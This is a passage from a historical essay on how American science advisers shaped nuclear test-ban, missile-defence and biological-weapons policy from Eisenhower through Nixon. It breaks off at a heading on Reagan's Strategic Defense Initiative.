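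Most senior physicists, however, did not turn against the government. Bridger finds that many disagreed with the campaign against Oppenheimer but still trusted private persuasion, and gladly took the new advisory posts that Eisenhower created after Sputnik. Rabi and Bethe were among them. In the meantime, Strauss remained Eisenhower's gatekeeper on nuclear testing, and Oppenheimer, the best-known scientist who might have contradicted him, no longer had a clearance.

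## Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisers and the nuclear test ban, 1954 to 1963

Eisenhower began to listen to a different group of scientists in the spring of Oppenheimer's hearing. On 27 March 1954 he met the Science Advisory Committee of the Office of Defense Mobilization, an obscure body that Truman had set up in 1951 and never consulted. Several of its members later advised Eisenhower to end nuclear tests, but there was no treaty until 1963, under Kennedy, and it still allowed underground tests.

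### Killian's panel and the U-2

Eisenhower met the committee a few weeks after the Bravo test, whose unexpectedly large yield had made people fear for the survival of whole societies. The meeting led to a study of surprise attack. The Technological Capabilities Panel, a group of 42 led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, carried out the study.

The panel reported in March 1955. Garwin writes in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that the panel's advice helped expand and speed up work on intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Its intelligence group, led by Edwin Land, the inventor of instant photography, originated the U-2 spy plane and the first satellites that returned film to Earth.

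Eisenhower could check Killian's advice on spy planes by seeing whether they brought back photographs. Killian therefore earned the president's confidence on practical matters before he advised on detecting nuclear tests, which Eisenhower could not judge for himself. Killian had also helped speed up the missile programme, so when he later argued for stopping tests, Eisenhower had little reason to think he simply disliked weapons.

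### Sputnik and the new committee

The president's good opinion at first gave the scientists little influence. Early in 1957 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, cut support for basic research by 10%. Isidor Rabi, who now chaired the Science Advisory Committee, complained to the White House. He and Eisenhower had been friends since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University, but Rabi got only sympathy.

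On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The satellite weighed 84 kilograms, but the rocket that carried it could deliver a weapon to Western Europe and perhaps farther. Eisenhower called in the committee on 15 October and asked whether the Soviets were pulling ahead of American science. Rabi replied that the United States still had some advantages but that the Soviets could soon pass it. He pointed out that many policy questions that reached the president had a strong scientific component, and he proposed a full-time science adviser. Killian asked for a committee to support the adviser.

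Eisenhower agreed to both. He appointed Killian on 7 November, and by 1 December the old committee had become PSAC, with direct access to the president. Rabi, Hans Bethe and Jerome Wiesner, who had been at the October meeting, all served on PSAC. Their expertise had not changed since the spring, so their greater influence probably came from their new access and the alarm over Sputnik.

Garwin recalls that PSAC's 18 members met for two days a month next to the White House. About a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did the detailed work. All members held high-level security clearances, so they could examine the secret evidence behind an agency's claims.

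### The Gaither report and the missile gap

The Science Advisory Committee had also sponsored a more alarming study. In November 1957 a panel named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, gave Eisenhower the report *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the panel expected America's position relative to the Soviet Union to be strongest for the next two or three years, and expected each country to be able to annihilate the other within 12 to 20 years. The panel wanted stronger defences and fallout shelters on an enormous scale.

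Intelligence estimates overstated Soviet progress on missiles, and by early 1960 politicians were talking of a coming "missile gap", but the gap did not exist. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that officials had sidelined dissenting opinions from the Army and Navy.

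Eisenhower distrusted the intelligence and thought that he understood military matters better than most people who were frightened by it. He could not rule out a missile gap, but he and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that if one opened in 1961, new American missiles would close it by 1962. He also feared the cost, and warned that the country must spend less on missiles "or go broke". He doubted that shelters were worth billions of dollars and worried that building them would push European allies toward neutrality.

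Eisenhower accepted some of the panel's concerns. He ordered a study of how to make American bombers less vulnerable, approved modest increases in defence spending and sped up work on reconnaissance satellites. But he opposed crash programmes "until scientific analysis demonstrates real promise of success".

Eisenhower had commanded armies and could weigh an expert's warning about military strength against his own experience. He had no experience in bomb design or seismology, so he depended much more on whoever was advising him about nuclear tests.

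### Strauss and the promise of clean bombs

Until the end of 1957, Eisenhower's advice on nuclear testing came mainly through Strauss. Eisenhower had his own doubts about testing. According to *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957), he asked Strauss on 15 May 1957 whether the weapons programme had reached the stage of "overrefining". But Strauss also chose many of the scientists who answered such doubts.

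In June Strauss brought Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills to the White House, where they spent 45 minutes with the president, Time reported. They told him that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with much less radioactive fallout. If they were right, concern about fallout was a reason to continue testing. Senator Henry Jackson had also heard about clean weapons on a visit to the Livermore laboratory, where the scientists hoped to make them "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

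All three visitors had ties to Livermore, which needed tests for its work. They may have been sincere, but nobody in the room had both the knowledge and the inclination to dispute their claim.

Eisenhower continued to rely on Strauss. On 9 August he told John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that he did not want to decide about the disarmament talks or Hardtack, a large series of tests planned for 1958, without hearing Strauss's view. An aide telephoned Strauss, who came to the president's office that afternoon, and Eisenhower approved Hardtack. This account comes from Strauss's own *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957) and may be biased in his favor, but it suggests that Eisenhower was seeking him out.

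### A second technical opinion

By early 1958 Eisenhower had noticed that the experts disagreed. Teller doubted that any inspection system would work, while Rabi wanted to stop testing if inspection was adequate. Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, proposed a two-year halt with 8 to 12 monitoring sites in each country. The Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed him.

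Killian responded to these conflicting views by suggesting that a panel study whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission for 8 January record his suggestion and the commissioners' approval of the first five members. Bethe, who favoured a ban, became chairman. The other nine members, listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, came from the weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Defense Department, the Commission and the CIA, so nobody could easily dismiss the panel as a group of Bethe's friends.

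The panel's report to the National Security Council, finished in late March, covered both detection and the value of further tests:

- About 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, together with inspectors who could go at once to suspicious sites and some rights to fly over both countries, could detect and identify all but small underground tests.
- Underground explosions were the main difficulty, because they resemble earthquakes. About 2,500 natural tremors a year would produce signals at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. The stations could identify 88% as earthquakes, which left about 300 in doubt. At 5 kilotons, only about 35 would be in doubt.
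- Ordinary bombs could replace clean ones for many purposes, because a bomb that explodes high enough for its fireball to miss the ground produces much less local fallout. This would not work against runways, railway yards or well-protected troops.
- The United States would be ahead in nearly every class of warhead by the end of 1958. If both sides went on testing indefinitely, the Soviet Union would probably catch up.

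The third finding directly answered what Teller and Lawrence had told Eisenhower nine months earlier. The fourth gave him a military reason to stop testing, since a halt would help preserve an American lead.

The panel did not recommend a ban. Its members could not agree whether one would help or harm the United States militarily, although the State Department's later summary describes them as supporting a suspension. PSAC then recommended in principle, with one member dissenting, that testing stop after Hardtack.

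*Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed the record of a meeting on 26 April where Killian and Strauss argued. Strauss said that America needed clean warheads for defensive missiles because these would explode over its own people. A year earlier, his claim would probably have gone unanswered, but Killian replied that PSAC had checked it and found that radiation would not reach the danger point even if the country fired every warhead it was expected to need. Killian also questioned whether small improvements were worth five more years of testing.

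But some of PSAC's reasoning rested on the same fear of Soviet missiles that Eisenhower had resisted. Killian's studies had found the Soviet Union well ahead in missile development. PSAC feared that the Soviets would propose a ban on missile tests while they had this lead, and thought that an early halt to nuclear tests would make it harder for them to link a missile test ban to a nuclear one.

Dulles wanted a halt to testing for political reasons. The Soviet Union had announced at the end of March that it would stop testing, and Dulles thought the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies if it looked indifferent to peace. PSAC's advice enabled him to make this argument without conceding that a halt would weaken the country.

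### The Geneva experts and the five-kiloton threshold

Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first work out whether a ban could be monitored. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries took part, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by Herbert Scoville, who had been the CIA's member of Bethe's panel, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

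The experts agreed that monitoring was feasible and proposed 160 to 170 stations on land and about 10 on ships, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The stations would be 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart. The need to detect underground tests largely determined the number of stations. The Americans expected the network to detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more with 80 to 90% confidence.

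This agreement moved the two governments from technical talks to treaty negotiations, which began in Geneva on 31 October with Britain as the third party. All three countries stopped testing soon afterwards. Frank Press, who was a delegate at Geneva in 1959 and later advised Carter, thought it unusual that scientists had opened the talks so that diplomats could build on their work (*Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test*).

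The scientific basis was weaker than it looked. Time reported that the 5-kiloton estimate rested on a single underground test in 1957. Bethe's panel had warned that nobody knew enough about how an underground explosion's power relates to the tremor it causes, and had asked for more tests.

### New data and the large cavity

The United States conducted several underground tests that autumn in the Hardtack II series. They produced weaker signals than expected, so the network could identify explosions with the promised confidence only at 20 kilotons and above. A 5-kiloton explosion would look like a much smaller earthquake than previously thought, and small earthquakes are far more common. The United States would therefore need either more stations or more inspections.

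PSAC announced the problem through the White House on 5 January 1959. Dulles would have preferred to withhold the data, let the talks fail and blame the failure on the Soviet demand for a veto over inspections. The Soviets refused to revise the 1958 conclusions and treated the new data as an American excuse for backing out.

The Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of scientists, tried to rescue the network. It proposed, among other things, putting about 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10, which it expected to make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the background noise. It also suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, where the Geneva plan had spaced stations 1,000 kilometres apart. If both grids had the same shape, those zones would need about 35 times as many stations, most of them on the territory of the Soviet government, which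 disliked having any.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the physicist Albert Latter then raised a theoretical objection that more instruments could not fully resolve. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends a strong wave through the ground. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is too low to crush the rock and the wave is much weaker.

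In spring 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that concealment could reduce the signal from an underground test by a factor of 10 or more, and in theory by much more (*Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*). With a tenfold reduction, a 50-kiloton test would look like a 5-kiloton one. Government scientists thought a cave big enough for 50 kilotons would be very expensive to dig and might be impossible. Because nobody had tested the theory, Killian said he could give no firm estimate of what the Geneva network could detect underground.

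Killian thought no monitoring system could be foolproof, but that inspection might still be useful if it made cheating costly and uncertain. Bethe's panel had made a similar point about repeated tests. If each test had an independent 30% chance of being detected, for example, a country that ran five would have an 83% chance of being caught at least once. A government that wanted to deter a test programme might accept such a system, but one that wanted to be sure of catching every violation would reject it.

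He suggested banning tests in the atmosphere first and extending the ban underground as detection improved. In his covering note, he said that he had not cleared his views with the State Department, the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. He had a kind of direct access that Oppenheimer's committee did not have in 1949.

In April the American delegation received instructions along these lines, to seek a full ban if the Soviets dropped their veto and accepted enough inspections, and otherwise a ban on tests in the atmosphere. John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Commission, had also argued in January for an atmospheric ban, so Killian was not the only source of the idea. The Soviets rejected both versions.

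At a second meeting of experts in December, the two sides could not agree on the new data. According to the State Department, Harold Brown of Livermore, another member of Bethe's panel, cabled McCone that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. Killian also accepted that detection would be imperfect but drew the opposite conclusion.

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had replaced Killian in July 1959, found a partial way around the problem. In January 1960 he proposed banning all tests whose seismic signal exceeded a certain strength, because instruments can measure a signal, while the size of a hidden explosion has to be inferred. The Soviets agreed in March to discuss a limit of magnitude 4.75, but they also wanted both sides to stop smaller tests. The Americans would stop those only for a fixed period while the two countries did joint research.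 On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2, the plane that had helped Killian win the president's trust, over their territory. The chance of reaching the treaty Killian wanted under Eisenhower then disappeared.

### Whether a monopoly of advice delayed agreement

Greene blames Eisenhower's delay in seeking a test ban on Strauss and his allies, who had monopolised technical advice. In his farewell address, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become "captive of a scientific-technological elite". Garwin reports that Eisenhower considered the lack of a test ban the greatest failure of his or any administration.

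The timing supports Greene. Eisenhower asked sceptical questions in May 1957 but still approved more tests in August. Within a year of appointing Killian, he had offered to suspend testing and opened negotiations.

But Eisenhower helped to create the monopoly. He had known Rabi for about a decade and trusted Killian from 1955, and he could have asked either about testing. Other things also changed in 1958, including the Soviet halt to testing and Dulles's fear of losing allies. Balanced advice might not have persuaded Eisenhower to stop testing sooner, because Bethe's panel thought it undesirable to stop before the Hardtack test series ended.

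Eisenhower still did not get a treaty after he had heard both sides. The State Department notes that he urged his advisers toward an agreement but did not overrule those who insisted on extensive safeguards. The Soviets also resisted inspection throughout. The monopoly therefore probably delayed Eisenhower's decision to negotiate, but there is much less evidence that it delayed an agreement.

Greene's case would be stronger if an earlier start could have produced a treaty before the Soviet Union shot down the U-2. James Goodby, who worked on the later negotiations, thinks the two sides came close in 1960. But negotiators starting in 1956 would have had no underground tests from which to estimate what seismometers could detect.

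### The treaty of 1963

By April 1961 Kennedy had decided to keep seeking a full ban. That summer the Soviet Union resumed testing, in a series that included a bomb of over 50 megatons. In September Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency employed its own scientists, and its director advised the president.

Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* gives the agency much of the credit for the treaty, though he was on its staff and may overrate its role. He points to two treaties the agency drafted in 1962, a full ban and a partial one that allowed underground tests. The Soviets rejected both in August, but the partial draft was ready when they changed their minds.

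Most accounts attribute that change mainly to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In December Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to accept two or three inspections a year. He apparently believed that an American negotiator had privately said three would be enough. The United States had recently been asking for 20, and Kennedy thought the Senate would never approve only two or three. At talks in New York in January, the Americans and British offered to accept fewer inspections if each was more thorough. The Soviets would discuss only Khrushchev's number, and the talks collapsed.

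Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, persuaded Kennedy to try again. In April they proposed sending special envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted in May. On 10 June Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 2 July Khrushchev for the first time accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without demanding a halt to underground tests. Negotiators began work in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty on 25 July.

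The contribution of Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, is harder to identify. Kennedy already wanted a ban, and Wiesner was no longer the only source of advice outside the weapons laboratories. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, a student article, credits PSAC with keeping the president informed and easing worries at home. Bridger sees the treaty as the culmination of a longer effort by leading physicists. They did their most useful work before 1963, by establishing which tests each side could monitor without sending inspectors into the other's territory. Soviet scientists also urged Khrushchev to accept a limited ban, which made it easier for him to do so.

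Concern about fallout helped determine which tests the treaty banned. Eisenhower believed public anger around the world would eventually force the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere, and by 1963 Congress strongly supported a ban on atmospheric tests. Kennedy spoke more often about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but a limited treaty did less to prevent that because other countries could still test underground.

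Leaving underground tests out of the ban avoided the dispute over inspections and reduced opposition in Washington. The Atomic Energy Commission had never liked a full ban but generally supported a limited one, and on 9 July its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, confirmed that the draft would allow American tests underground. The Joint Chiefs individually opposed even this treaty. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, asked for a review, but the secretaries of state and defense resisted the request, and Kennedy went ahead.

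The treaty lasted, though the laboratories continued to develop weapons through underground tests. Seismologists have since concluded that the network proposed in 1958, which was never built, would have far exceeded what officials then thought a full ban required.

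## Missile defence and biological weapons under Johnson and Nixon, 1964 to 1973

After the test ban, many of the same scientists turned to missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. American science advisers thought these defences would speed up the arms race. They failed to stop President Lyndon Johnson from approving a limited system in 1967, but five years later his successor, Richard Nixon, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that nearly banned ABMs. Nixon also gave up biological weapons, as a Harvard biologist had urged. In 1973 he abolished PSAC.

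### The case against missile defence

Early in 1964 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, who had headed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, took a paper called "Ballistic Missile Defence and the Arms Race" to a conference of scientists in Udaipur, India. Gell-Mann recalled that it dealt with the dangers of defending big cities. Herken dates the paper to December 1965, but Adler cites it from the Udaipur proceedings.

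Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, reports that American scientists were making two claims. The first was that a country facing a missile defence would build more warheads, because that was the cheapest way to overwhelm it. The second was that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first would face only a weakened reply, which its interceptors could stop more easily than a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Gell-Mann therefore considered it stabilising to defend a missile base, which protects a country's ability to retaliate, and destabilising to defend a city.

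Ruina explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) why a partial defence was of little use. If defenders shoot down 10% of a force of 100 ordinary bombers on each raid, 90 are left for the second raid and 81 for the third, which limits the total damage. But one bomber with a nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Even a defence with a 90% chance of stopping each warhead would have a 65% chance of letting through at least one of ten.

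The cost comparison depends heavily on decoys. Suppose an interceptor costs $1 million, the defender fires two at every incoming object, and a warhead with its share of a missile costs $4 million. The defender can counter one more warhead for $2 million, so defence is cheaper. Now suppose the attacker spends another $1 million on nine decoys that look like the warhead on radar. The defender has to fire 20 interceptors at the ten objects, and pays $20 million to counter an attack that cost $5 million. At these prices, two decoys for each warhead are enough to make attack cheaper than defence.

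These prices are only illustrative, but they show that the argument fails if radar can pick out the real warhead. The defender can make this possible by waiting until the atmosphere slows the lighter decoys. But an interceptor fired that late can protect only a small area, so the defender needs a battery at every city, while the attacker can choose which city to overwhelm.

Gell-Mann had already written a report on the subject. He recalled that it had little influence, apparently because some of the officials who mattered lacked the clearance to read it.

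### The meeting of January 1967

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to put the Nike-X missile defence system around 25 cities. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed the plan. When they met Johnson in Austin on 6 December 1966, missile defence was one of only five major issues they had not settled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966).

On 4 January 1967 Johnson heard both sides again, this time with the four men who had served as the president's science adviser since Sputnik: James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig, then in the post. Herbert York, formerly the Pentagon's research director, also attended. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records what each told him.

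McNamara offered Johnson three choices. He could do nothing, build a "thin" system, or build Nike-X to protect people in 25 cities from a Soviet attack. The thin system might stop a few Chinese missiles or an accidental launch, and would cost $4.2 billion, and probably 25 to 50% more than that. The official estimate for Nike-X was $13 billion, but McNamara thought $20 billion was more realistic and expected the cost to reach $40 billion over ten years.

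All five scientists opposed the large system. Wiesner said each side would build more weapons than it needed to beat the other's defences, so defences would increase the deaths in a war. York agreed, and pointed out that defences would save lives only if installing them were the last move in the arms race. Hornig reported that three science advisory panels had reviewed the issue, and concluded that an effective defence was not feasible. Wiesner added that he had spent much of his career working on air and missile defence and no longer believed in it.

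The scientists were less united about the thin system. Kistiakowsky thought pressure to expand it would be irresistible, and that China could get around it by exploding a dirty bomb off the American coast. York wanted only to continue research. But Killian accepted that a first step might give the United States an advantage in negotiations, and Hornig said he would tend to support a limited system if it helped secure a freeze. Johnson summed up that the Chiefs wanted a full system and the scientists said no. If he did build something, he said, it should be the thin system, because it might help him negotiate.

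McNamara agreed that it might help but warned that "once you start you are pregnant".

### Why Johnson approved a smaller system

In September 1967 McNamara announced in San Francisco that the United States would build a missile defence against China. In the same speech, which Johnson had approved in advance, he explained why no system could protect the country from the Soviet Union.

The threat from China does not convincingly explain the decision. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials generally agreed that a Chinese attack would be "suicidal". Wiesner had told Johnson that 4% of the American B-52 bombers could cause at least 150 million Chinese casualties.

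Domestic politics explains the decision better. The Chiefs had argued for years that the Soviet Union was ahead, and Nixon, who was seeking the presidency, made the same charge in public. The Soviet Union had begun to put interceptors around Moscow, and intelligence analysts disagreed about whether a second network, Tallinn, could stop missiles or only aircraft. McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. A thin system let Johnson answer these critics for perhaps $6 billion instead of $20 billion or more.

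Johnson rejected the system that all five scientists had opposed most strongly and chose one that Killian and Hornig had been willing to consider. Von Hippel's description of the decision as one that Johnson took despite his science advisers' arguments is therefore accurate for Kistiakowsky and York, but not for all five. The scientists may have helped to keep the system small, but they told Johnson little that he could not have heard from McNamara, his defence secretary, who was already making most of their arguments. Their value to him may have been partly political. He told them he would decide with greater confidence because they had come, and he could now turn down the Chiefs with the support of advisers to three presidents.

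### The argument reaches Congress

The new system, Sentinel, was to have 17 sites. The Defense Department chose to put some of them in the suburbs of large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. The long-range interceptors carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nearby residents feared that one would explode by accident.

In March 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, both senior government advisers, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could confuse or blind the system's radars. They argued that any country able to build intercontinental missiles could also build the decoys needed. Members of Congress, who were already hearing from angry suburban residents, now had a technical argument they could follow.

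Nixon took office in January 1969, moved the interceptors away from most cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main task was now to protect American missile silos, which by Gell-Mann's reasoning was less dangerous. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings anyway and invited scientists who opposed the system as well as Pentagon officials. The Senate split evenly on funding the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Von Hippel thinks this near defeat persuaded the administration to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip with the Soviets.

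In 1967 five eminent scientists privately urged Johnson not to build any missile defence, but failed to persuade him. In 1969 scientists campaigned publicly against the system and nearly stopped it, although suburban protesters had already given Congress a reason to listen to them.

### How arms control reached Moscow

The Soviet government also had to be willing to give up missile defence. In Adler's explanation, leaders depended on theories because nobody had fought a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He argues that an American epistemic community supplied those theories.

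Its members included physicists who had worked on weapons, as well as economists and mathematicians from RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND had studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling and others developed the idea that an agreement should protect each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither would gain by attacking first. Such an agreement did not have to abolish weapons, which had been the aim of earlier disarmament plans. The journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in 1960, and an expanded edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

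Wiesner had joined this community after directing the staff of the Gaither study. The panel called for shelters, but he left the study convinced that protecting Americans in a nuclear war was not feasible.

Adler argues that the American government chose the community's ideas as the basis for negotiation, that the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and that the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty of 1972. He offers this as an alternative to theories that explain cooperation between states by the balance of power alone.

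The ideas spread partly through the Pugwash conferences, of which the Udaipur meeting was one. These meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Their first secretary general was Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project. Participants did not formally represent their governments, but many of the Americans also advised theirs, as the historian Audra Wolfe told The World.

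Gell-Mann and Ruina showed their paper to the Soviet delegation before anyone else. The head of the delegation was deeply sceptical at Udaipur but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal talks. Two American scientists who met him before and after those talks thought they had changed his view. From the mid-1960s a smaller Soviet-American study group, organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, continued the discussion. At a Pugwash conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders in Moscow noticed the disagreement.

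The evidence is weakest on whether the Soviet scientists influenced their leaders. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), showed that the scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but there is very little evidence of what the scientists told them. In a report he drafted in 1972, Millionshchikov credited the treaty to the informal talks. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, he was trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

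### Whether the treaty needed the scientists

The two governments had other reasons to agree. Adler himself notes that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, wanted to make their new equality in nuclear weapons permanent, and hoped to improve relations with the West and save money. Nixon could trade away a system that Congress barely supported. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, without agreeing on which mattered most.

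These motives explain why both governments wanted an agreement, but they less easily explain why the Soviets agreed to limit defences in particular. McNamara had told Johnson that the Soviet Union spent two and a half times as much as the United States on defence against attack, and he described its wish to protect Moscow as "almost theological". A government with those priorities would not obviously give up missile defence to save money.

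Rani thinks two explanations of why the Soviet Union signed the treaty are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped that missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings about an arms race were probably crucial. Or their technical advisers may all have concluded that it would not work, in which case the leaders lost little by giving it up and would have signed anyway. Advisers would have mattered in the second case too, but they would have been Soviet engineers judging a weapon, as German physicists had in 1942, rather than the scientists who went to Pugwash.

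The treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site with 100 interceptors. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both countries still kept adding offensive weapons, and were on their way to 10,000 long-range warheads, even though the treaty limited the defences that scientists had expected to cause such a build-up.

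The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) rejects the view that American restraint ends arms races, and argues that it survives because few people know the history. The size of the later arsenals supports the institute's objection. But defences did affect some decisions. The Pentagon had sped up its Poseidon missile partly as a hedge against a full Soviet defence, as Ruina and Gell-Mann had predicted. Defences were one cause of the arms race, and the treaty did not remove the others.

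### The failure to stop multiple warheads

Poseidon carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that could each hit a different target. On 2 June 1969 Ruina and George Rathjens, another arms-control specialist, sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a memorandum proposing a moratorium on MIRV tests.

Time mattered because neither side would rely on a complicated new weapon before testing it in flight, and the other side could observe the flights. After the tests, satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them, so a ban would require inspectors to look inside the missiles, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to allow.

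Nixon did not adopt the moratorium. The United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970, and the agreements of 1972 did not ban them.

Ruina and Rathjens failed to persuade Kissinger even though they knew him. He had sat with both of them in the Soviet-American study group, where the Americans proposed to discuss new technology that could upset the strategic balance, according to a record at the National Security Archive. But they were asking him to hold back a weapon that the armed services wanted and in which the United States was ahead. The earlier case against missile defence may also have hurt them. Scientists had spent years explaining that adding warheads was the cheap way to counter interceptors, and MIRVs added warheads without requiring more missiles. With no treaty yet in place, a military planner could accept everything Ruina had said about defence and conclude that the country needed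 MIRVs.

### Nixon and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had more success with Kissinger that year. They knew each other from Harvard, and Meselson sent him arguments against biological weapons while the government was reviewing its policy. He thought a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological weapons, and that by developing them the United States would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction that they could use against it.

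On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. The United States destroyed its stocks and in 1972 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons internationally.

Meselson's friendship with Kissinger helped him get a hearing, but Ruina and Rathjens also knew Kissinger. The larger difference was in what the military would have to give up under each proposal. Commanders had little use for biological weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather, whereas MIRVs were central to their plans for nuclear war. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had asked for the review himself. The Joint Chiefs were more reluctant, but without Laird's support they were poorly placed to resist.

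The decision also avoided a dispute that the Johnson administration had failed to resolve. According to the Office of the Historian, Johnson's officials mostly agreed that the country should promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, but they disagreed about whether the promise would cover tear gas and defoliants, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons covered neither, so he did not have to take anything away from troops in the field.

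It is hard to say how much of the decision was due to Meselson. A PSAC panel had also advised ending the programme, and Laird might have achieved the same result without either of them. Meselson's most distinctive contribution was probably the argument about poorer countries, which gave Nixon a reason to give up the weapons in the national interest even if no other country did. That reason mattered because the convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a very large biological weapons programme, but the American renunciation lasted.

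### The end of PSAC

Presidential advisers had spoken in public before, but usually in support of the president. Kistiakowsky testified for the test ban treaty in 1963 at the Kennedy administration's request. In a conversation that The Harvard Crimson published as *Presidential Advisors*, he told Wiesner that he had felt "vague qualms" even then. Wiesner pointed out that Kistiakowsky had been supporting the administration.

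The Vietnam War made it harder for scientists to keep their objections private. Kistiakowsky opposed the war but helped to design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese troops, hoping that it would reduce the fighting. Bridger recounts that military leaders instead used his research to increase it. Kistiakowsky and a few others resigned quietly, while students and younger scientists accused the advisers who remained of complicity.

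Under Nixon, several advisers began to oppose missile defence openly. Garwin, who had led a White House review of a planned supersonic airliner, testified against the aircraft in Congress. Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Nixon abolished PSAC and the post of science adviser in 1973, and Bridger thinks the public opposition to these two projects finally led Nixon to abolish them.

Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, had called an earlier article by Wiesner and York "dirty pool". Those who shared his view had a serious argument that a president who expects advisers to campaign against him will tell them less and choose them for loyalty. They could also argue that listeners may assume an adviser's public claims rest on secret evidence that nobody else can check.

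The advisers' defenders could reply that Congress also had to decide whether to pay for these projects, and that few independent experts knew enough to question the Pentagon's claims. If advisers stayed silent, Congress would hear only from the projects' supporters. Garwin and Bethe had made their case against missile defence without using secrets. The rule that Nitze's side wanted was also applied unevenly, since nobody had complained when Kistiakowsky testified for a treaty the president favoured.

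Gottstein and Matz think advisers should normally explain the options and their risks and leave the choice to politicians, but they also think scientific institutions have a duty to speak up about dangers that the authorities seem to have missed. This does not settle the dispute over missile defence, because Johnson and Nixon had heard the warnings and decided to go ahead. An adviser who has been overruled can resign before speaking publicly, which protects the president's confidence in the advisers who stay but gives up any chance of persuading him in private.

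The advisers who went public had more effect on missile defence and the airliner than they had achieved in private, but doing so hurt their successors. Bridger finds that later presidents drew more of their science advisers from military and industrial work, and often expected them to approve projects that the White House had already chosen.

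## Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and Gorbachev's response, 1982 to 1988

After signing the ABM Treaty in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union largely stopped trying to defend themselves against each other's missiles. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would try again. His programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars because it relied on lasers and other weapons in space. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, had to decide whether to build something similar. Some of his scientists thought the Soviet Union did not need to match SDI because cheap countermeasures would defeat it.

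### Teller and the X-ray laser

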